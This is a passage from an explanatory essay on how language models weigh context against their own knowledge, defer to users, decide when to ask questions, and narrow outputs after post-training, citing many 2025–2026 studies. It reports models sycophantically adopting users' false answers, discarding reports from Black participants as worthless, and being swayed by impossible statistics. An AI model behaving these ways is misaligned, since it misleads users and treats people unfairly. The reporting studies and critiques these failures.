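where all the probabilities are for cases in which the two sources conflict. If the size of the disagreement is equally distributed in both situations, its likelihood ratio is 1. It reveals that there is a conflict but not which side to take.

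### The GRACE benchmark

Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this, because right and wrong contexts might differ in other ways that affect the size of the disagreement. Pham Van and Tran therefore built GRACE, a benchmark that asks the same question with different contexts. Each context is a set of facts from the database Wikidata. One version is correct, another lacks the fact that gives the answer, a third replaces that fact with a false one, and a fourth includes both the true and false facts. The model's stored knowledge stays the same, so any change in its score comes from the context.

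They compared an ordinary prompt, which they call the plain reader, with methods that amplify the context's effect on the model's word probabilities. CAD amplifies it by a fixed amount, and AdaCAD amplifies it in proportion to how far the probabilities with and without the context diverge. The first three columns of figures below cover 267 questions that the model, Llama-3.1-8B, could answer correctly by itself but for which the context was wrong. The last column gives the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones when the context was correct, across all 675 questions.

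| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong | Net score, correct context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% | 55.7 |
| CAD | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% | 60.3 |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% | 66.8 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 32.2% | 51.3% | 16.5% | 57.6 |

AdaCAD was the best method when the context was correct and among the worst when it was wrong. Its main effect was to produce wrong answers where the plain reader had declined to answer. At the first word of the answer, its average weight on wrong contexts was 0.375 when the model had learned the answer and 0.367 when it hadn't, a difference well within chance. The weight was also somewhat higher for a wrong context than for the correct version of the same question. A large disagreement was therefore, if anything, a weak reason to distrust the context, but AdaCAD gives the context more weight when the disagreement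 is larger.

The plain reader's 19.9% shouldn't be taken as typical. The same prompt gave a wrong answer in 72.4% of such cases with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model, because Qwen usually copied the false fact where Llama declined to answer.

### A remedy and its limits

Pham Van and Tran's system keeps the two sources apart until the end:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the subject. It does this six times, since it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
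2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true.
3. The model reads the question, the context and the notes, and reports separately what the context says and what it knows itself.
4. Another small program estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts the answers taken from the context to fit the stated value of $\pi$, and picks the most probable answer if it is above 50%.

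The adjustment multiplies an answer's odds by the odds of $\pi$ divided by the odds of the 25% share used in training. Suppose the program gives an answer from the context a 40% chance of being right, or odds of 2 to 3. If 75% of contexts are right where the system is in use, the odds rise ninefold to 6 to 1, or about 86%, and the system answers instead of declining.

The notes raised Qwen's accuracy from 8% to 67% on questions it could answer without the context but for which the context was wrong. When $\pi$ matched the true share of right contexts, the whole system did at least about as well as the best fixed method at every tested mix of right and wrong contexts. It did much better when many contexts were wrong, but this advantage disappeared when nearly all were right.

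The system needs someone to supply $\pi$, which the researchers knew in these tests. It also needs accurate probabilities, but those it produced on unfamiliar material were inaccurate. On ClashEval, a benchmark in which 89% of the documents contain altered facts, the version using Llama assigned its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. It beat most other methods on this benchmark but did worse than one that ignored the documents. Notes also can't help when the model lacks knowledge of the subject. On questions about housing law, which Qwen got wrong 60% of the time, the system had a net score of 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader.

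*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that no fixed weight on the context works both when the context is true and when it is false. Its method amplifies the context only if the model's top choice is more probable with the context than without it. Unlike the size of the disagreement, this comparison gives a basis for choosing between the context and the model's own knowledge. When the context was false, the method raised the share of correct answers from below 6% to between 16% and 33%. That is still low, perhaps because a false statement can also make a model confident.

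### Judging a source by its description

When nobody supplies $\pi$, a model has to estimate a source's reliability from the context. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so that the models had no relevant prior knowledge. In general the models favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. This is a sensible starting point, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Repetition adds evidence only if the repeated reports are at least partly independent. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models tended to favor whichever evidence came earlier.

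Models can also give weight to claims that only appear rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates. In some versions, one source described a plausible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error dozens of times too small for a sample of 2,400. Adding the impossible statistics to the method description increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Yet when the models reviewed that claim alone, they nearly always spotted the impossible margin.

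Telling the models to check the statistics mostly made them more skeptical of everything. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source with the statistics, the influence of the impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, while that of the valid ones fell from 0.68 to 0.50. The checklist helped the model tell them apart somewhat, but few users or developers would know the flaws in advance. Medical wording may also make false claims harder for models to detect. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a study of 20 models whose safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language.

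The opposite error is to discard a report because of who made it. Arnold and colleagues asked models to judge which of two urns a colored chip came from, partly using a report from another participant who had drawn a chip from the same urn. The participant told the truth 80% of the time, but the models had to estimate this rate. Only the participant's description varied. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its higher reasoning setting, estimated the reliability at exactly 50% in 46% of sessions with a participant described as Black and 9% with one described as white. At 50% the likelihood ratio is 1, so the report has no effect on the judgment. Luna's other estimates were slightly higher for the Black participants. Other models behaved differently, and Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report in this way.

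The models' most common justification was that they had no record of the participant's honesty. But not knowing how reliable someone is doesn't justify treating their reports as no better than a coin toss. If the participant's reliability is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, the right figure for a single report is the average, 75%.

A warning that reports "are not always accurate" made matters worse. At its lower reasoning setting, Luna's rate of discarding reports rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. Feedback worked better. The researchers scored the models over 12 rounds and revealed after each whether the report had been true. By the end, the racial gap in trust had nearly vanished in four of five setups. Chatbots rarely get such feedback from users, but developers could provide it in training wherever they can check what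 people reported.

### When the user has an opinion

Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) counts a model as rational if it responds to new evidence or a good argument, and as yielding to social pressure if it responds only to the user's certainty. This distinction is too sharp, because people who are certain may be right more often than people who aren't, in which case their certainty is evidence, though often weak.

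In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by asking models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person's opinion, and with the user's own opinion. The user had no special knowledge of the questions, such as how someone else's negotiation would end, so any extra shift when the opinion is the user's is hard to justify as a response to evidence. In the main test, the third person's opinion multiplied GPT-4o mini's odds by about 1.4, and attributing the opinion to the user instead multiplied them by only about 1.08 more. For the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, that change of speaker multiplied the odds by about 3.2.

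Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with what Bayes' rule implied from the models' own estimates. Agreeing with the user increased a model's error if the model had already moved too far toward an outcome. It usually reduced the error if the model had moved too little, but only by luck.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested newer models by attributing the same false answer to different sources. The models followed an expert or a textbook more often than the user, and the user more often than an unnamed friend. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better track record. Whether the user would see the answer made little difference, which suggests that the opinion affected the models more as information than through a tendency to please the user.

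In a test where half the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus also adopted suggestions from sources described as reliable only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus looks much better if judged only on deference to users, but it also ignored most of the good corrections.

A user's report of a source deserves less weight than the source itself. Suppose a textbook is right 98% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a likelihood ratio of 49, and users correctly report what it says 90% of the time. The user's report is then right about 88% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only about 7.6. Yet Shapira and colleagues found that most models moved nearly as far when the user said a lookup tool had returned an answer as when the tool actually returned it.

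### From documents to users

GRACE tests retrieved facts, not claims made by users, so its lessons extend to users only by inference. The reasoning about fixed rules applies to "always believe the user" and "never believe the user" because it holds for any two sources that can disagree.

Some evidence also suggests that models handle users and outside sources in related ways. When Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 internal weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, the models also became less responsive to experts and reference works. When the researchers repeated the selection using only these outside sources, about a third of the same weights reappeared, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples, so the overlap is partial. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction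 in a model's internal activity controls whether it follows the context or its own knowledge. A direction they learned from simple factual conflicts also worked on tasks with retrieved documents, memory and rules.

But users differ from documents in ways that affect the right prior. In GRACE the model often has the answer in memory, but it has no memory of this user's fever to compare with the report. Users also choose what to mention. The same person can be almost always right about their age, often wrong about the cause of a rash, and no better than average on tax law, so a single value of $\pi$ for everything a user writes would be too low for some statements and too high for others. It would be better to set $\pi$ separately for each kind of claim, using checked samples where they exist, as they do for penicillin allergy.

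## What to do when the request leaves the case open

Sometimes a user doesn't supply a false or doubtful detail but leaves out one that the right answer depends on. Suppose a user asks how long before a flight to arrive at the airport, but doesn't say whether the flight is domestic or international. The usual advice is two hours for a domestic flight and three for an international one, so the request is underspecified. A model can respond in four ways:

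1. Answer for the typical case: "Two hours."
2. Answer and state the assumption: "Two hours, assuming your flight is domestic."
3. Cover the main alternatives: "Two hours for a domestic flight, three for an international one."
4. Ask: "Is your flight domestic or international?"

Covering both cases is clearly best here, because it takes only a few extra words and suits everyone. The choice is harder if the user wants a seven-day itinerary and hasn't said whether they are bringing small children, because covering both cases would mean writing two itineraries.

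### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip and doesn't say whether children are coming. Answering a question about this would take the user 1 minute, and a wrong assumption would waste 10 minutes. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is bringing children, which is the less common case. It should be estimated from people who send such requests, not from travelers in general. Assuming no children without asking wastes $10p$ minutes on average, so the model should ask if $p$ is more than 10%. In general, the threshold is the time needed to answer the question divided by the time a wrong assumption would waste.

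This compares asking only with a silent assumption. Suppose it takes 0.1 minutes to read "I've assumed you're traveling without children". If that is wrong, 90% of users notice and correct it, at a cost of 2 minutes, and the other 10% lose the full 10 minutes. The average cost of stating the assumption is then

$$0.1 + p\,(0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10) = 0.1 + 2.8p.$$

This is less than the cost of a silent assumption if $p$ is above 1.4%, and less than the cost of a question if $p$ is below 32%. The option of stating the assumption therefore raises the threshold for asking from 10% to 32%. Other costs give different thresholds:

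| Change to the example | Assume silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 1.4% | 1.4% to 32% | above 32% |
| Only half of users notice a wrong assumption | below 2.5% | 2.5% to 15% | above 15% |
| An unnoticed mistake costs 100 minutes | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 8% | above 8% |
| A question costs 3 minutes | below 1.4% | above 1.4% | never |
| Nobody can correct the mistake in time | below 10% | never | above 10% |

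The last row matters most for models that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. Stating an assumption doesn't help if the user reads it after the files are gone.

Covering the alternatives works well if there are few of them. If each extra case takes half a minute to read and each question takes a minute to answer, covering both cases of one missing yes-or-no detail is faster than asking about it. Two missing details make four cases, and reading the three extra ones takes 1.5 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for two questions. But three missing details make eight cases, and reading the seven extra ones takes 3.5 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for three questions.

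Some users will also leave when they get a question instead of an answer. If one in ten leaves and spends 5 minutes finding the answer elsewhere, the average time that asking takes users rises from 1 minute to 1.4. A model can reduce this added time by giving a provisional answer along with the question, as in the example of the feverish traveler.

When a model makes an assumption, it does not have to assume the most likely case. Most children have no nut allergy, but a model that suggests cookies for a school party should probably leave out the nuts. Leaving them out does very little harm if no child is allergic, while including them could put an allergic child in the hospital.

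### What models assume when nobody tells them

A developer who builds a product on a language model writes one prompt, or set of instructions, for thousands of conversations. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) describes a prompt for a travel adviser that covers tone, budgets and dining but not visas. If the model also leaves them out, a user could follow its itinerary and be unable to enter the country.

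Yang and colleagues tested how often models fill such gaps. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers checked how often GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met the 10 it left out.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travelers about the weather. One would expect this if models learn what is usual, because a summary suits nearly every explanation, while a weather warning suits only some trips.

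An unmet requirement isn't necessarily a mistake. Yang and colleagues kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important, so many developers might not have wanted it. The low figure for conditional requirements still gives developers a reason to state the ones they care about.

Unstated requirements were also less stable. Switching to a newer model from the same family reduced performance by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce easy-to-skim text, unless the prompt asked for it. A developer who had tested the older version and relied on its defaults might not have noticed the change until users complained.

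Stating every requirement in the prompt, the obvious solution, made the models less reliable. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, but others were met less often for no obvious reason. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but no developer can list every circumstance that might call for a different answer.

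Yang and colleagues got better results with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. It improved performance by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The program left out 53% of requirements overall but 77% of the format requirements, presumably because the models tended to meet the format requirements anyway. People who write their own prompts could similarly leave out what any reader would assume and describe what is unusual about their case.

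### Wrong assumptions that persist

The calculation for stated assumptions depends on a user being able to correct a mistake in 2 minutes, which is possible only if the model then abandons its assumption. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models often fail to do so. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which seems to take 3 hours. In another message, the user adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so the boy gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

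The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received the details gradually than when they received the complete instruction at the start. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they scored only about 5% lower, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models' best conversations were only 16% worse than with the complete instruction, but the gap between their best and worst conversations more than doubled. A model could therefore solve a problem in one conversation and fail on it in the next.

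Laban and Hayashi trace much of this to early assumptions. The models tended to offer complete answers before they had enough information, then relied on those answers even after new details showed they were wrong. Longer replies made matters worse because they contained more assumptions, which the models could confuse with what the user had said.

Repeating the details helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received the complete instructions at once and 59% when it received them gradually. Its score rose to 65% if each message repeated everything the user had said so far, and to 77% if the user gave a single recap at the end. So when a conversation has gone wrong, a user may do better to start a new one with all the details in the first message.

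The models in this experiment, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old, and they weren't told that more details were coming. The 39% figure may therefore be too high for current models. But any tendency to stick with early assumptions is a reason to ask more often. Suppose that in the itinerary example the model fails to recover from a third of corrections, and each failure takes another 10 minutes of the user's time. The threshold for asking then falls from 32% to about 16%. A question also spreads the request over two messages, but it doesn't leave a wrong draft for the model to build on.

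### Stopping the search too soon

A model that decides to ask for more information still has to request the right things and judge when it has enough. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested this on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026). Each case had three rounds, from the patient's first visit to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request test results and other information, one item at a time, before giving a diagnosis and recommending treatment.

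The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Several asked for just one or two items in that round, although it included genetic results that were critical for choosing a treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that asking for more would have improved a given model's score, since stronger models may be better at both asking and medicine.

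Braitsch and colleagues also report that 65.6% of the diagnoses that weren't fully correct in the first round were still not fully correct in the last. They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first impression. But the last round required a more specific diagnosis, and about half of the diagnoses that were correct at first were also not fully correct by the end. Most of these named the right disease but not its exact subtype, which suggests that the errors came more from missed details than from anchoring.

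Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of the diagnoses it had not gotten fully right at first, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14. The quality of a model's written reasoning was a poor guide to whether it had asked enough questions. On a scale designed for assessing doctors' reasoning, 91% of the models' explanations scored as high quality. A model can explain well how the facts it has support its conclusion without identifying which facts are missing.

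The test provides little evidence about whether models ask for too much information, because it barely penalized relevant requests. In real hospitals, medical tests cost money and delay treatment, and in ordinary conversation many users would resent seven questions in a row.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's rules allow all of these responses except a silent guess about something important. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline from an earlier version of the Model Spec. The October 2025 version acknowledges that OpenAI's defaults "will not work for all users and contexts" and tells the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask about those assumptions as appropriate. The word "appropriate" leaves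 the model to judge when to ask, which seems unavoidable given how much the consequences vary.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent as one of five values behind the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible, seek clarification as needed, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

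The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's concern is paternalism, but the warning is also a good reason to state assumptions, because users can reject only the assumptions they can see. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell et al.) treats each reply as a policy for everyone who might have sent the same message.

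### Replies as policies

One can write this idea as a formula. Let $P(s \mid m)$ be the share of people sending message $m$ who are in situation $s$, and let $U(y,s)$ be how much good reply $y$ does for someone in that situation, with harm counted as negative. The best policy is the reply with the highest value of

$$V(y) = \sum_s P(s \mid m)\, U(y,s).$$

A warning can make a reply better even when 99% of the people asking would prefer the reply without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for the usual dose of a common painkiller, and that 10 of them have a liver disease that makes this dose dangerous. Giving only the dose does 1 unit of good for each of the other 990 people and 200 units of harm to each of the 10, for a total of −1,010. Adding a sentence about liver disease makes the reply slightly more tedious and reduces the good to 0.9 units for each of the 990.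 If the warning protects the 10 people with liver disease, the total is 891.

$V(y)$ is also the expected benefit to a single user about whom the model knows nothing except the message. The policy view therefore doesn't require a model to sacrifice one user for the others. It is useful mainly as a reminder to consider all the senders, since it is easy to picture a typical one and forget the rest. It also draws attention to how the senders might change. If people learn that a certain detail gets them a different reply, some will include it when it isn't true, and $P(s \mid m)$ will change.

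### When the typical reply harms an unusual reader

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, offer a hard case for this approach. A user writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" A model would typically take this at face value and suggest going to the police or into hiding. Garcia and colleagues think this advice suits most people who might write that. But if the user has paranoid schizophrenia and no cartel is involved, the same advice can reinforce the delusion. Persistent delusions can damage people's relationships, interfere with medical treatment and put them in danger.

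The user's situation differs from the typical one, and so does the way they read the reply. A person with paranoia may take even a neutral sentence as a threat. $U(y,s)$ therefore has to reflect how each reader will interpret the reply, not just whether the advice would be sound for someone who understood it as intended.

Even if the model could tell that the cartel was imaginary, it would still have to choose how to respond. A psychiatrist might acknowledge the patient's fear without endorsing the belief, gently challenge the belief, or steer the conversation elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues explain that each approach can be right, depending on the patient's state and trust in the psychiatrist. Playing along with the delusion, by contrast, is generally harmful.

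Asking questions may not work either. People in acute crisis may be unable to describe their state of mind, or may not realize that a missed meal or a family argument is relevant. A text-based chatbot can't see a tense face, and a long series of questions can worsen the distress. Garcia and colleagues describe an anxious patient who is running out of medication during a snowstorm while the partner who usually calms them is stuck at work. A model given the diagnosis but not these circumstances might suggest calling the partner, which could make the patient feel even more alone.

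More training on psychiatric conversations should help with common conditions, but patients with the same diagnosis differ widely. Garcia and colleagues cite a study that counted 227 possible combinations of symptoms in major depression. Constantly monitoring each patient's location, phone use and vital signs would supply more context but would also invade their privacy, and a paranoid patient who knew about the monitoring could get worse.

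### Certification in stages

Since they think no technical fix can remove the problem, Garcia and colleagues propose to manage it by controlling where chatbots provide psychiatric help. Their scheme, which they call dynamic contextual certification, approves a system only for a particular use with a particular group of patients. It has four phases:

1. Clinicians closely supervise a trial in a low-risk setting, such as support for people with mild depression or anxiety, and look for situations in which patients misread the replies.
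2. Researchers test the system on similar groups, such as people who have both depression and anxiety, without assuming that the earlier results will carry over.
3. The system becomes more widely available, but only for the uses and groups that have passed these tests, and with records that allow investigators to trace failures.
4. Monitoring continues indefinitely. A major update to the model or a new group of patients requires new tests, and evidence of harm can lead to the withdrawal of approval.

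This resembles how regulators handle drugs, and it has a similar drawback, since patients go without help during testing. Garcia and colleagues consider the objection that few people would misread a chatbot in this way, so this much caution would do more harm than good. They reply that about 23% of Americans have some form of mental illness, and that the relevant rate is the one among psychiatric patients, not the general population. They also argue that rare but severe harms justify strong precautions, and that a few bad outcomes could cause lasting distrust of medicine.

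The argument from severity is the strongest of these. The 23% figure includes many conditions that don't affect how people interpret a message, as Garcia and colleagues partly concede. But severity is also a reason for access, because some people who can't get help will be seriously harmed. The patient in the snowstorm couldn't have seen a therapist either, and Garcia and colleagues accept that a chatbot with a suitably limited role might still have helped.

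### Treating every sender as a patient

Certification also can't settle how a general-purpose chatbot should respond to the message about the cartel, since people can send it to any chatbot. An overly cautious developer might have the model treat every such message as a symptom, which would be a serious mistake when a cartel really is threatening the user. It could delay a call to the police, and a frightened person who is advised to see a psychiatrist may stop asking for help.

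The model would do better to acknowledge that the user is frightened, ask whether they are in immediate danger, tell them to call emergency services if so, and suggest contacting someone they trust, without confirming or denying that a cartel is involved. This is close to OpenAI's rule for signs of delusion or mania. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added examples in October 2025 of how to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

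Invented numbers can show how well this compromise holds up:

| Reply | Benefit if the threat is real | Benefit if it is a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Take the threat at face value | 10 | −10 |
| Treat it as a symptom | −20 | 5 |
| Acknowledge the fear and check for danger | 8 | 3 |

With these figures, acknowledging the fear is the best policy if the threat is real for between 7% and 87% of senders. This reply avoids serious harm both to senders who face a real threat and to those who don't, though it isn't ideal for either group. The model therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of each group's size.

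It is hard to guess what share of people who tell a chatbot that a cartel is chasing them are deluded. Garcia and colleagues treat the literal reading as typical because most people who say that someone is chasing them mean it and are right. But few people ever become the target of a cartel, and those who do may be more likely to call the police or a lawyer than to consult a chatbot. The share of deluded senders could therefore be much larger than the rate of paranoia in the population suggests. Other senders may be joking or writing a story.

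Further details can move the probability outside this range. If the user says they testified against a cartel member last month and have since received threats, the model should give specific advice about police protection. If they say the cartel is sending them messages through the television, it should avoid supporting the belief and encourage them to get medical help soon. It should still ask whether they are safe, since a person with delusions can also be in real danger.

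## How post-training narrows outputs to the typical answer

When a request has many good answers, post-trained models tend to give the same few. For example, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. This is called mode collapse, after the statistical mode, the most common value in a distribution. Switching to another chatbot may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and found that different models often give strikingly similar responses.

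Base models vary their answers much more than post-trained models do, so post-training must cause much of the narrowing. The best-known explanation is that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer familiar text.

### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from a finding in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. If raters do this too, the reward used in training contains a bonus for typical text. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives it, since a base model gives high probabilities to text that resembles what it has often read. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, they write the reward as

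$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer actually is, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' typicality bias. The last term, $\epsilon(x)$, is noise that depends only on the prompt. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, an answer ten times as probable as an equally good one gets about 0.23 more reward.

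The first section gave the formula for the ideal outcome of post-training. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the base model, which is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ used there, so the formula becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Now put the biased reward into this formula. The bonus contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{base}}}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels. This leaves

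$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their base probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. If $\gamma$ is 5, the most typical joke gets 97%, and the least typical one appears about once in 8,000 replies.

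None of the jokes has become better or worse. Even a slight preference for familiar text among raters can produce this effect if $\beta$ is also small, because the effect depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$.

### What the ratings show

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. An answer's odds of getting the higher rating were 1.4 to 1.5 times as high when it was more typical than the other answer by one standard deviation.

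This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with typical text, but weaker evidence that they reward typicality itself, because two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be easier for a base model to predict. Part of the estimated $\alpha$ could therefore belong in $r_{\text{true}}$.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula for $\gamma$, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the test used the average per token (a word or part of a word). For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the unconverted figure gives a $\gamma$ of 6.7 and the converted one gives about 1.03. The bias could still matter a great deal, since with the same $\beta$, a difference of one standard deviation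 in average typicality would change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of more than 30. But the test doesn't show how sharp any real model's distribution should be.

The study also doesn't show that the bias caused mode collapse in a particular model, because it measured ratings and not the effect of training on them. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same answers, removing the typicality bonus from one model's ratings, and compare how varied their outputs are.

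Developers also use models as raters, which might have a typicality bias of their own. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small model families through post-training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of them. The stories became more predictable, by 7% to 9% per token in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, post-training barely increased their preference for the more predictable one. The estimated increase was below one percentage point in every case, although the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

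Post-training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the stories appeared. It also made them unreliable at judging which story was more creative. One judge chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to reward creativity could get output much worse than a typical story.

### How a majority becomes a stereotype

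Sharpening has more serious effects when the answers describe people. If a base model accurately describes 70% of patients with some illness as women, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one raises the share to 84%, and cubing them instead raises it to 93%. The model then describes nearly all the patients as women.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 for 36,000 descriptions of US patients with 18 medical conditions. Both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender is more common among real patients. o3-mini got the share of women wrong by more than 20 percentage points for 10 of the conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 12. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two older models for 250 simulated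 UK patients each and found that very young and old people were missing. Sharpening would also have this effect, since it removes the rarest cases first.

Sharpening explains the results for race less well. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that 74% of the hepatitis B patients OLMo-7B-Instruct described were Asian, while about 21% of US adults with the disease are. The model also described 69% of sarcoidosis patients as Black, compared with about 38% in US studies. Sharpening favors the largest group, so sharpening the real distribution can't plausibly raise the Asian share of hepatitis B patients from 21% to 74%.

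A better explanation may be that these models confuse a group's risk with its share of the patients. Suppose a group makes up 6% of a population and its members are four times as likely as other people to have a disease. They account for only about 20% of the cases. Someone who pictures the typical patient as a member of that group has neglected the base rate, as did the students who thought Tom W. must be studying computer science. Docking and colleagues found signs of this in a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model chose patients' race and gender on the grounds that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures. The two models in their study overrepresented Black patients by medians of 44 and 31 percentage points.

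The base model's distribution may also be wrong before any sharpening. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 made 90% of 1,000 heart failure patients men, although about half of real patients are women. An even split stays even at any value of $\gamma$, so if sharpening contributed, the base model must already have favored men, perhaps because medical writing has described men more often.

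Fiction shows even more clearly that a model's default answer is not always the most common one in its training text. Models given little direction often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) shows that the name is uncommon in literature, on the web and even in post-training data. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data for the open model OLMo 3 contained any of the 11 unusual words that mark this kind of story, but these stories strongly influenced what the model wrote. The paper suggests that post-training may favor stories with the least risk of offensive content, but leaves this for others to test.

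### Can sharpening make a model ignore a detail?

Under the formula, typicality bias can explain a model's stock answer to an unusual case only if certain conditions hold.

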